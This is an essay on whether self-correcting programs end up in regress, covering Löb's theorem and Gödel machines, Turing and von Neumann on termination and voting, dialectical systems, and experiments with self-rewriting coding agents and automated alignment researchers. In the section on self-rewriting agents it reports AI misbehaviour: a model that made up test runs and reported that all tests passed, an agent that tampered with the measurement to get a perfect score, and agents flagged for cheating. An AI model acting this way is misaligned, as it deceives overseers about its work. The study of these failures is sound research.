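Löb's theorem limits the claim about collapsing the levels. The required statement covers all later rewrites, but the machine has to prove it. Suppose the machine evaluates a proof searcher that is twice as fast. Schmidhuber gives doubling the speed of part of the searcher as a case where the proof may be easy. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. The machine will carry them out because its axioms prove them useful, so it seems to need the principle that whatever its axioms prove useful is useful, which it can't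 prove in general.

A Gödel machine may be able to avoid the principle in particular cases. If the new searcher produced the same rewrites at the same times as the old one and left the spare time to the problem solver, the machine could compare the two futures without knowing whether the rewrites were good. It could also calculate the consequences directly if its remaining life were short and its environment simple. Löb's theorem rules out the most natural general argument for letting a successor rewrite itself freely, but not every proof that the machine might need.

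The machine might also never find a useful proof for more ordinary reasons. Schmidhuber acknowledged that it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and that one can construct environments in which it never proves anything useful. He thought this should not worry people, because they cannot do much without a proof either. But programmers often adopt a new method because it did better in tests, without proof that it will keep doing better.

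Even if a short proof exists, the search may take too long. The initial searcher tests every proof-writing program, giving each a share of the time that depends on its length. If the language has two instructions, a program of 100 instructions gets a share of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The searcher might take about 10³⁰ steps to reach it, or about forty trillion years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber's claim that the search is optimal ignores such constant factors. He hoped the machine would find ways to reduce them, but it has to find the first useful proof with the searcher it starts with. A better initial searcher, or well-chosen theorems added as axioms, would shorten the search.

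Some proofs are easy. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, and a machine whose initial problem solver first spends a very long time on preparations. A short proof could show that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever. The machine might even delete its proof searcher to save time, which would end its self-correction.

### The demand that creates the barrier

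Under Löb's theorem, the sorting program can still modify itself by installing any worker that it has proved sound. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the program has to prove, in a system no stronger than its successor's, that everything the successor will ever prove is true.

The same barrier can arise when no program changes. Suppose the sorting program borrows workers from a separate program that tests them by finding proofs in L. If the sorting program requires a proof in L that all such workers are sound, it gets stuck at step 3 again. Demski and colleagues also apply their notion of trust to agents that are not versions of each other, including people deciding whether to trust an AI system.

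An owner can avoid the barrier by leaving part of the program fixed. In *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with the tiling problem, Demski says that new theorems of this kind will need new ideas. A commenter on the post suggested that researchers might make more progress by accepting a fixed level in the learning algorithm, since the Löbian obstacle adds a lot of difficulty. The program would then never have to approve a replacement for that level, though the owner would still need a reason to trust the level itself.

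A program can also accept evidence that falls short of proof. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines this with a fixed level. It keeps the underlying AI model frozen and allows each change to the parts around it only with a statistical certificate, which counts against a fixed budget for errors. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Schmidhuber, describes today's self-improving agents as systems that turn experience into greater capability. Such a program has reason to reject a change that fails a test, but it doesn't have to reject a change just because it can't prove that its successor will always be right.

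## When repeated correction comes to an end

According to premise 5, the series of corrections never ends, and only a last correction would leave the program corrected. But some programs do reach a last correction, and in many cases the conditions for this can be stated exactly. A program also probably doesn't always need to reach one, because some systems work only as long as they keep correcting themselves.

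### A machine left to itself

In his 1948 report, Turing described networks of simple units, each of which is either 0 or 1 at any moment. Each unit gets signals from two units, one of which may be itself. If both signals are 1, the unit becomes 0 at the next moment. Otherwise it becomes 1. The table shows his example network of five units at six successive moments.

| Unit | Signals from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
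|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network is in the same condition at moment 6 as at moment 4. Since each condition determines the next, the network will alternate between two conditions forever. Five units have only 32 possible conditions, so the network had to repeat one eventually, whatever its connections. Turing noted that a machine of this kind with N units becomes periodic within 2ᴺ moments if nothing interferes with it.

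Stoddart's monitor for halting relied on the same fact about computers with a finite memory. A program's rules are part of that memory, so if the program corrects itself without input or random choices, its rules eventually either stop changing or cycle through the same versions. The program cannot be extended endlessly, because a version that is better than all the earlier ones must be new, and a finite memory allows only finitely many versions.

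A computer can detect the repetition without keeping a list of earlier versions. It runs two copies of the process, one twice as fast as the other, and compares their conditions after each move of the slow copy. In Turing's network, the copies first match after four moves of the slow copy and eight of the fast one.

As with Stoddart's monitor, the limit is usually too high to be practical. It also doesn't apply to a machine with a teacher, since any new signal may take the machine out of its cycle.

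### A quantity that can only fall

Turing proposed a more useful way to show that a process ends in *Checking a Large Routine*, a talk he gave in Cambridge on 24 June 1949. According to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, the published version contained several transcription errors, and F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones published a corrected version in 1984. *How can we reason about software* (Leroy, 2021) presents the talk as one of three founding works of program logic, the study of how to prove things about programs.

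Turing began with the example of adding five four-digit numbers. Someone checking the sum has to check it all at once, because of the carries. But if the total of each column is also written down, the checker can take the columns one at a time, in any order, and then do one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to help their checkers in a similar way, by making assertions about the states the machine can reach.

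His example is a routine that computes n! (n factorial) using only addition. Once it has 3!, which is 6, it gets 4! by adding 6 three more times. A number r records which factorial the routine has reached, and a number s counts the additions. The assertion at one point in the routine is that a certain place in the store contains r!. The checker confirms that if this is true, the instructions that follow will make the next assertion true, and repeats this for each assertion around the loops. The routine stops only when r has reached n, so the result is n!.

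These assertions do not show that the routine ever stops, since a routine that ran forever would never give a wrong result. Turing therefore asked the programmer for a quantity that decreases continually and vanishes when the machine stops. For the factorial routine he suggested

2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k,

where k is a small number that depends on the point the routine has reached. A whole number cannot keep falling without going below zero, so the routine must stop. Turing added that one can arrange for the quantity to be an upper limit on the remaining time. Programmers still use the method. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, adapts the example for Why3, a tool for verifying programs, and uses n − r as the falling quantity for the outer loop.

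Suppose the sorting program has seven faults, and every repair removes at least one and adds none. The number of faults is then a quantity of Turing's kind, and correction ends after at most seven repairs.

No checker can count the faults in every program, but the repairer can count something easier, such as how many of a fixed set of 1,000 lists the worker gets wrong. If the repairer keeps a change only when that number falls, it will keep at most 1,000 changes and never return to an earlier version, because every earlier version got more lists wrong.

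The repairer may still end up with a bad worker. Suppose the program with two incompatible checkers keeps a change only if fewer checkers reject the result. Each version of its worker fails one checker, so the program stops alternating and keeps the version it started with.

If a process is certain to end, the number of steps it has left is a falling quantity of this kind. The hard part is finding one that somebody can verify, and the halting theorem implies that no method can always tell whether such a quantity exists.

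### Repairs that add faults

The argument fails if a repair can add as many faults as it removes, because the count may then never fall. But it still works if minor faults increase, as long as more serious ones decrease. When Turing's routine finishes one factorial and moves on to the next, n − r falls by 1, while r − s rises by 1 and k rises from 1 to 5. The total still falls, because the change in n − r subtracts 2⁸⁰ and the other two changes add only 2⁴⁰ + 4.

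An owner could rank faults in the same way, counting wrong answers as serious and slow ones as minor. Suppose the program has two serious faults and three minor ones, and the first repair removes a serious fault but adds fifty minor ones. Correction will still end if repairs of minor faults never add faults. The repairer can remove a serious fault only twice, and between those repairs the number of minor faults can only fall. Nobody can say in advance how many repairs this will take, because repairing a serious fault might add any number of minor ones. Turing mentioned that a pure mathematician would naturally use an ordinal as the falling quantity. Ordinals cover this case too, because a descending sequence of ordinals always ends.

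If any repair can add faults of any kind, whether correction ends depends on how many faults a repair adds on average. Suppose each repair removes one fault and adds an average of m new ones, however many faults the program has. If m is less than 1, a program with k faults needs k/(1 − m) repairs on average. Ten faults take an average of 12.5 repairs if m is 0.2, and 100 if m is 0.9. If m is greater than 1, correction may never end, and the faults tend to multiply.

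Premise 4, that every correction calls for another, implies that m is at least 1. This may be true of a bad repairer, but an owner would have to check its record to find out, because it does not follow from logic alone.

### Correction by majority vote

Computers also make errors of functioning. In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann studied machines whose parts fail at random. One example is a memory unit that should stay on once it has been switched on. If it makes an error in 1 per cent of its cycles, the chance that it is still on after 100 cycles is about 57 per cent. That chance approaches one half over time, until the unit's state no longer shows whether it was ever switched on. A machine with parts like this needs correction for as long as it runs.

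Von Neumann considered running three copies of a machine and taking a majority vote on their outputs. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3h² − 2h³. The part that counts the votes, the voter, also makes errors, with probability e. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. The new error rate is therefore

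e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³).

Three copies of this whole arrangement, including its voter, can then take part in another vote, and so on. The table shows the error rate after each round for a good voter and a bad one.

| Rounds of voting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.0106 | 0.0103 |
| e = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.272 | 0.309 | 0.337 |

With the good voter, the error rate levels off near 0.0103. It cannot fall below the voter's own error rate, e, because nothing corrects the last voter. Von Neumann showed that if e is below 1/6 and the copies start out right more often than not, the error rate levels off below one half. If e is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss.

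Every checker in this regress is fallible, as premise 3 allows, but checking still helps. After a few rounds, adding another voter makes almost no difference.

Each round triples the number of parts, and von Neumann called the method impractical. It also works less well in a general network, where some voters do not receive three copies of the same signal. His rigorous proof for that case requires e to be below about 0.0073. He then tried another method, in which a bundle of many lines carries each message, and the message counts as "yes" if nearly all the lines are on. The result no longer depends on a single last voter. If e is small enough, a designer can make the chance of a wrong message as low as they want by using enough lines.

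The computer scientist Peter Gács later designed a row of simple cells that needs no separate voters. Each cell repeatedly updates its state based on its own state and its neighbours', with a small probability of a random error each time. Groups of cells act as the cells of a larger row, groups of those groups act as the cells of a still larger one, and so on. Each level repairs bursts of errors that are too big for the level below. Gács proved that an endless row of this kind can compute reliably forever, though the full version of his proof is more than 200 pages long. The levels of correction in such a row have no last member, but the row still works, contrary to the second half of premise 5.

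### Versions that fail together

Von Neumann's calculation assumes that errors are independent. He thought it "a good deal more realistic" to let them depend on one another, but he made the simpler assumption for the time being. That assumption is clearly wrong for copies of a faulty program. Three copies of the original sorting program all turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, so a vote among them gives the same wrong answer.

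An owner might therefore ask different people to write the versions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random tests, and every version was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on over 1,200 tests, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently, and as many as eight failed at once. They concluded that calculations based on independence could exaggerate the benefits of voting, not that voting was useless.

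Suppose each of three sorting programs gets 10 per cent of lists wrong. If their errors were independent and the voter were perfect, the final error rate would be 2.8 per cent. But if all three programs get the same 5 per cent of lists wrong, the final error rate will be at least 5 per cent, even if more programs with the same weakness are added.

### Settling without a signal

Correction can also end without anyone being able to tell that it has. In March 1965, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published two papers on procedures of this kind, one by E. Mark Gold and the other by Hilary Putnam. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) considered decision procedures that may "change their mind" any finite number of times. The machine prints a finite series of yeses and noes, and the last answer has to be right, but there is no sign that it is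 the last.

For example, a procedure can settle the halting problem in this way by first answering "no", then running the program and changing the answer to "yes" if the program stops. The sorting program's checker can use the same method to judge workers that always stop. It starts with "sound", tries every possible list in turn, and changes its verdict to "faulty" if the worker gets one wrong. As with the machine that provisionally accepted statements about every number, the checker's owner never learns that a favourable verdict is final.

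If workers may run forever, no checker can always settle on the right verdict. For any machine M that prints digits, we can build a worker that, given a list of n numbers, runs M until it has printed n digits and then sorts the list. This worker sorts every list correctly if and only if M prints digits forever, so a checker that always settled on the right verdict about workers could also settle correctly whether any machine is circle-free.

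Any checker for that question fails on a contrary machine that obtains its own text and tracks the checker's changing verdict on it. The machine prints a digit whenever the current verdict is "not circle-free" and waits whenever it is "circle-free". If the verdict settles on "circle-free", it is wrong because the machine prints no more digits. If it settles on "not circle-free", it is also wrong because the machine prints digits forever.

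The owner may be unable to tell when correction has ended, even if every correction reduces some quantity. Suppose a repairer wants the shortest program that sorts ten particular lists correctly. It starts with a worker that does this and runs all the shorter programs side by side. Whenever one of them sorts all ten lists, the repairer adopts it and continues with the programs shorter than that one. Each change makes the worker shorter, so the number of changes is finite, and the last one produces the shortest program. But some shorter programs may still be running, and no method can always determine whether they will finish. Schubert (1974) studied problems of this kind, including harder ones that require taking limits repeatedly.

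A repairer can add the right answer to a table whenever the program makes a mistake, instead of rewriting a rule. Kelly and Schulte (1995) point out that a finite table can correct any finite number of errors. If a worker gets only three lists wrong, three entries are enough. So if no program can do a task perfectly, every program that attempts it makes infinitely many errors, because otherwise a table would make it perfect. Patching a halting predictor one answer at a time therefore never ends. The original sorting program also makes infinitely many errors, since there are infinitely many lists with repeated numbers, but a single change to the worker's rule would correct them all.

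### Systems that revise their own axioms

In the 1970s, the logician Roberto Magari designed what he called dialectical systems, which change their own axioms by trial and error. According to *Comparing Dialectical Systems* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025), he meant them to show how mathematicians or research communities refine their beliefs.

A dialectical system has an ordered list of possible axioms, which it adopts one at a time while deriving their consequences. When it finds a contradiction, it looks for the shortest initial part of its current list that is enough to produce a contradiction, and it rejects the last axiom in that part. It also withdraws all the later axioms and tries them again one by one. Suppose the list begins like this:

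1. Some input lists contain the same number twice.
2. The output contains every number as often as the input does.
3. Each number in the output is larger than the one before it.

The three axioms together lead to a contradiction, so the system rejects axiom 3 and keeps the other two. The same conflict made the program with two checkers alternate forever, but here the order of the axioms resolves it. If axioms 2 and 3 changed places, the system would reject the requirement to keep every number.

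*Dialectical systems with replacement* can also revise an axiom instead of rejecting it. *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) introduced this option to bring Magari's systems closer to mathematical practice. In Andrews and San Mauro's example, 2 is a counterexample to "all prime numbers are odd", so the system replaces this axiom with "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd". In the list above, the system could replace "larger than" with "at least as large as", which would give the sorting program the right standard.

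If the system can only reject axioms, and its logic is consistent, each axiom eventually stops changing, although the endless list as a whole may not. The system either keeps the first axiom forever or rejects it once. After that, it can reject the second axiom at most once more, and so on. Andrews and San Mauro note that no finite stage can show that the current axioms are consistent, because a contradiction may still turn up later.

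When a system can replace an axiom, that axiom may never settle. Suppose the first axiom is "no list has more than ten numbers", and the system raises the limit by one each time it finds a counterexample. The axiom never returns to an earlier version, so this is a case of endless extension, but no version is true. Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Trial and Error Mathematics*, show that the later axioms cannot settle either, because the system withdraws them and begins again from that point after every replacement. They call this a loop, and Andrews and San Mauro state that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system has one.

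Andrews and San Mauro proved that systems that can both reject and replace axioms can settle on some sets of beliefs that systems with only one of these abilities cannot. This does not imply that those beliefs are more likely to be true.

Amidei and colleagues show that a consistent system that follows the rules of classical logic can settle on a complete theory. One of their examples extends Peano arithmetic. This does not contradict Gödel's first theorem, because no computer can list the statements that the system finally accepts. A computer can only list the statements the system accepts at the moment, some of which the system may later withdraw.

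Any complete theory of arithmetic that a system reaches in this way also contains false statements. The negation of Gödel's sentence G could be one of them, since no contradiction would ever reveal that it is false. If all the theory's statements were true, the procedure would settle on the right answer to every question about whole numbers, including whether any given machine is circle-free, and the contrary machine shows that this is impossible.

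## What programs that rewrite themselves have done

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. Since 2025, several groups have instead built programs that rewrite themselves and then test whether the new version works better. None of these programs got stuck in an infinite regress, but many of their corrections failed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It could rewrite its own code, including its tools and the order of its steps, but it could not change the language model.

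The Darwin Gödel Machine repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High-scoring agents with few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model reads the log of the parent's earlier attempts at test tasks and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive. Promising agents then attempt more tasks, which gives a more accurate score.

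The agent is therefore both worker and repairer, and the test tasks are the checker. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from real software projects, each with tests to check the solution. The first agent solved 20 per cent of them. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent. In a separate experiment with Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full collection rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

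Many of the changes were ones a programmer might have made. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but a later version could replace a single passage. Another change made the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to pick the best solution.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. In one, the original agent wrote all the new agents, so the repairer never improved. The best of those agents solved 39 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, so a repairer that stayed the same could produce about two-thirds of the 30-point gain. Another version had no archive, and each working agent replaced the one before it. That version reached only 23 per cent. The SWE-bench comparison seems to rest on one run of each version, so the exact differences are uncertain.

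Premise 3, that correcting rules may be faulty, was clearly true of these agents. Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. If a program replaced itself with each new version untested, and each change carried this risk independently, it would have about one chance in 800 of still being able to edit code after ten changes. The archive prevents this loss because a failed change produces a useless copy but leaves the parent intact.

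The archive also lets the program build on changes that make it temporarily worse. Two of the steps leading to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score, and a repairer that kept only immediate improvements would have rejected them. When Zhang and colleagues always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, the best result was 39.7 per cent.

It is less clear how far the improvements carry over to other language models. When both agents used a newer model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks and the original agent solved 19 per cent. On Polyglot, with the same newer model, the best agent scored only 36.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for the original. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but a gain of about one percentage point is weak evidence.

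### Judging a program by its descendants

An agent that is good at programming tasks may still be bad at producing better agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) therefore judge an agent by its own test results and those of all its descendants.

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 40 of 100. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its descendants pass 70 of 100. A and its descendants together have passed 46 of 110 tests, or 42 per cent, while B and its descendants have passed 74 of 110, or 67 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B as the next parent, although A itself scored higher.

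In experiments by Wang and colleagues, this measure correlated at 0.78 and 0.63 with how much an agent's line eventually improved. The measures that earlier systems used correlated at 0.44 at most. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides separately whether to create a new agent or retest an existing one, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. Its best agent solved 56.67 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems in the comparison. The search beat earlier systems while using less than half as much processor time.

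Wang and colleagues prove that a program with access to the true long-term value of each line of descendants could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, that the program can repeat tests under the same conditions, and that only the final agent's score matters. Schmidhuber's original machine had a single life, with no repeated tests, and its proof search used resources. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also has only an estimate of each line's value, so the theorem does not guarantee that its changes are improvements.

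The same comparison included SICA, a self-improving coding agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that SICA uses its best agent so far to produce the next one. SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45 per cent of its budget, which shows that self-correction can end because something breaks.

### An editing procedure that can edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for proposing improvements, and the agents could not change them. *Hyperagents* describes a version in which the agent can also rewrite the part that proposes and makes changes. That part starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

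One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Across five runs, the median accuracy of the best agents on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The starting score is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and random guesses in that format would have scored about 50 per cent. But the median stayed at 0 when the original editing part made all the changes, so improving that part clearly helped. The ordinary Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59 per cent after people adapted its instructions to the task, and the difference from 71 per cent could be due to chance.

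A further experiment tested whether the editing part had become better at correction in general. The researchers took it from agents that had worked on judging papers and designing rewards for training robots, and stopped it from changing. They then used it to produce agents for the new task of grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the median gain was 63 percentage points, compared with 0 for the original editing part. Transferring only the editing part gave a gain of 62 points, and transferring only the part that did the task gave 10.

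This is good evidence that a program can improve its own repairer, but weaker evidence that such improvements build on each other without limit. When the editing part was allowed to keep changing for 200 rounds, agents with the transferred experience reached 64 per cent on the mathematics task and agents that started from scratch reached 61 per cent, a difference that could also be due to chance.

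The table compares the three systems.

| System | What it may rewrite | What stays fixed | How it detects faults | What ends a run | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and order of work | Language model, method of proposing changes, archive rules, tests | Programming tests | A limit of 80 rounds | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified |
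| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Language model, search rules, tests | Programming tests, totalled over each line | A computing budget | Best score of 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with hyperagents | The agent's own code, including the part that makes changes | Language model, choice of parents, tests | Test scores for each task | A limit of 80 to 200 rounds | 0% to 71% on paper decisions |

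### Did any of the regresses appear?

These systems have no regress of checkers because the final checker is a set of tests that the agents cannot rewrite. The agents therefore cannot correct a fault in the tests. *Hyperagents* describes the tests as one example of a fixed boundary that every real system has somewhere, such as its hardware or its objective.

A program can also be wrong about whether it has run a test. When given a very long text, the language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes made up a test run and reported that every test had passed. Zhang and colleagues used the machine to look for a remedy, and one agent got a perfect score by interfering with the measurement instead of solving the problem.

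The records in *Hyperagents* include something close to alternating correction. One version of the program that judged papers accepted only 25 per cent, and the program's stored notes describe it as too harsh. A later version accepted 53 per cent. Soon afterwards another version accepted 94 per cent, with accuracy down from 61 per cent to 52. The program recorded that it had over-corrected and rewrote its instructions to reject borderline papers.

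The program had a record of its earlier versions and their scores, and it had started storing such notes itself. It could therefore try to combine the strengths of two versions instead of reacting only to the latest mistake. Without a memory, a program could swing between harsh and lenient versions forever. The archive and the limit on rounds also kept one bad correction from trapping the search.

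These experiments cannot show that a program can extend itself endlessly, because every run had a limit. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving, and *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), which analyses their published figures, calls the result "not a proof of unbounded self-improvement". A fixed test could not prove this anyway. An agent that solves 40 of 200 tasks can solve at most 160 more, even if it keeps improving in ways the test does not measure.

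A longer run could also make the program worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such programs, describes preventing degeneration as a challenge that comes with more open-ended self-improvement. The 80-round run on SWE-bench did not degenerate overall, but nearly half of its new agents could no longer edit code.

Some self-modification may need no long search. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that writes new tools for itself while working on a problem. On 60 SWE-bench Verified problems, the agent solved five more (8.3 percentage points) than the best of three earlier systems, SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. With the language model Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 77.4 per cent of the full collection. Scores are hard to compare between systems that use different language models, because a better model can raise the score without any improvement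 in self-correction.

### Language models that revise their own answers

A simpler form of self-correction changes only the program's answer, not its rules. A person asks a language model a question, then asks the same model to look for mistakes in its answer and revise it.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that revision sometimes made their results worse. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are wrong may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

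Suppose, as a made-up example, that in each round of revision a model corrects 10 per cent of its wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of its right ones. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right at first, the model corrects 20 and spoils 40, which leaves 780 right. The number keeps falling, but more slowly each round, and approaches 667. If only 500 answers are right at first, the number rises towards 667.

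In general, if the model corrects a fraction *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction *b* of its right ones, the share of right answers approaches

*f* / (*f* + *b*).

When the score levels off, the model is correcting about as many answers as it spoils. Individual answers may keep changing forever while the score stays the same, so a steady score doesn't show that correction has finished. The same rates of correcting and spoiling can make one set of answers better and another worse, depending on how many were right at first.

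Outside feedback helps by lowering *b*. If a reliable test stops the model from changing any right answer, *b* is 0, and the share of right answers approaches 100 per cent as long as every wrong answer has some chance of being corrected. Programming tasks often have such tests, but questions about history may not.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found more ability to self-correct. They inserted errors into the step-by-step reasoning of several openly available models and let the models continue. The models often recovered across a range of mathematical datasets, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by returning to correct reasoning without mentioning it. Even models without special training in long reasoning could do this. They suggest that the training of newer "reasoning" models strengthens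 an ability that was already present.

This is compatible with the earlier finding because the tasks were different. Huang and colleagues asked models to revise their own answers. Silver and colleagues planted errors and tested whether models recovered from them within a single answer. A planted error may be easier to detect than one caused by the model's own misunderstanding, which is likely to affect the check too. Recovery within one answer also doesn't show what would happen if a model kept revising that answer.

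### Automated researchers that repair other models

Language models can also search for ways to correct the training of other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents from the model Claude Opus 4.8 to do this. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a smaller model for about 30 minutes, looked at the score, then tried something else. Five agents worked on each alignment failure and shared their findings. They stopped after 48 hours or when the score no longer improved.

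Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, which included deception, inventing information, revealing private information, and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. They also chose the measure of success, which combined three to five existing tests for each failure. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed. For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 closed half the gap.

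They then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers instead of adding them. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent, but the geometric mean is 0. So an agent cannot get a good score by passing one checker and ignoring another. If two checkers were incompatible, like those in the sorting example, no method could score well, and the search would run until the time limit.

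The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements also appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements did not carry over like this when the agents optimised for only one test. The sorting program had the same weakness when it checked only the order of the numbers.

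The methods reduced the failures but did not remove them. In two comparisons on models' tendency to agree with false beliefs, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas about seven of the failures. The agents' best methods outperformed the best human ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods that a monitor had flagged for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

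In most of the study, one model repaired a different, less capable one. In an experiment that came closer to self-correction, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model from the same company. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent in simulated conversations about the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the finished Opus 4.8. Since Sonnet 5 had used those conversations to choose the data, the score may overstate how well the repair works elsewhere.

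Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten failures together, because reducing one can make another worse. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten. This rule guards against a cycle in which fixing one failure worsens another that must then be fixed in turn, but not against damage that the tests do not measure.

None of these experiments changed the model that did the repairing, so they do not test whether a series of repairers would keep improving. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow as failures become harder to observe. Some failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, so an agent could try far fewer methods in the same time. Others may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them, so the agents would have no score to improve.
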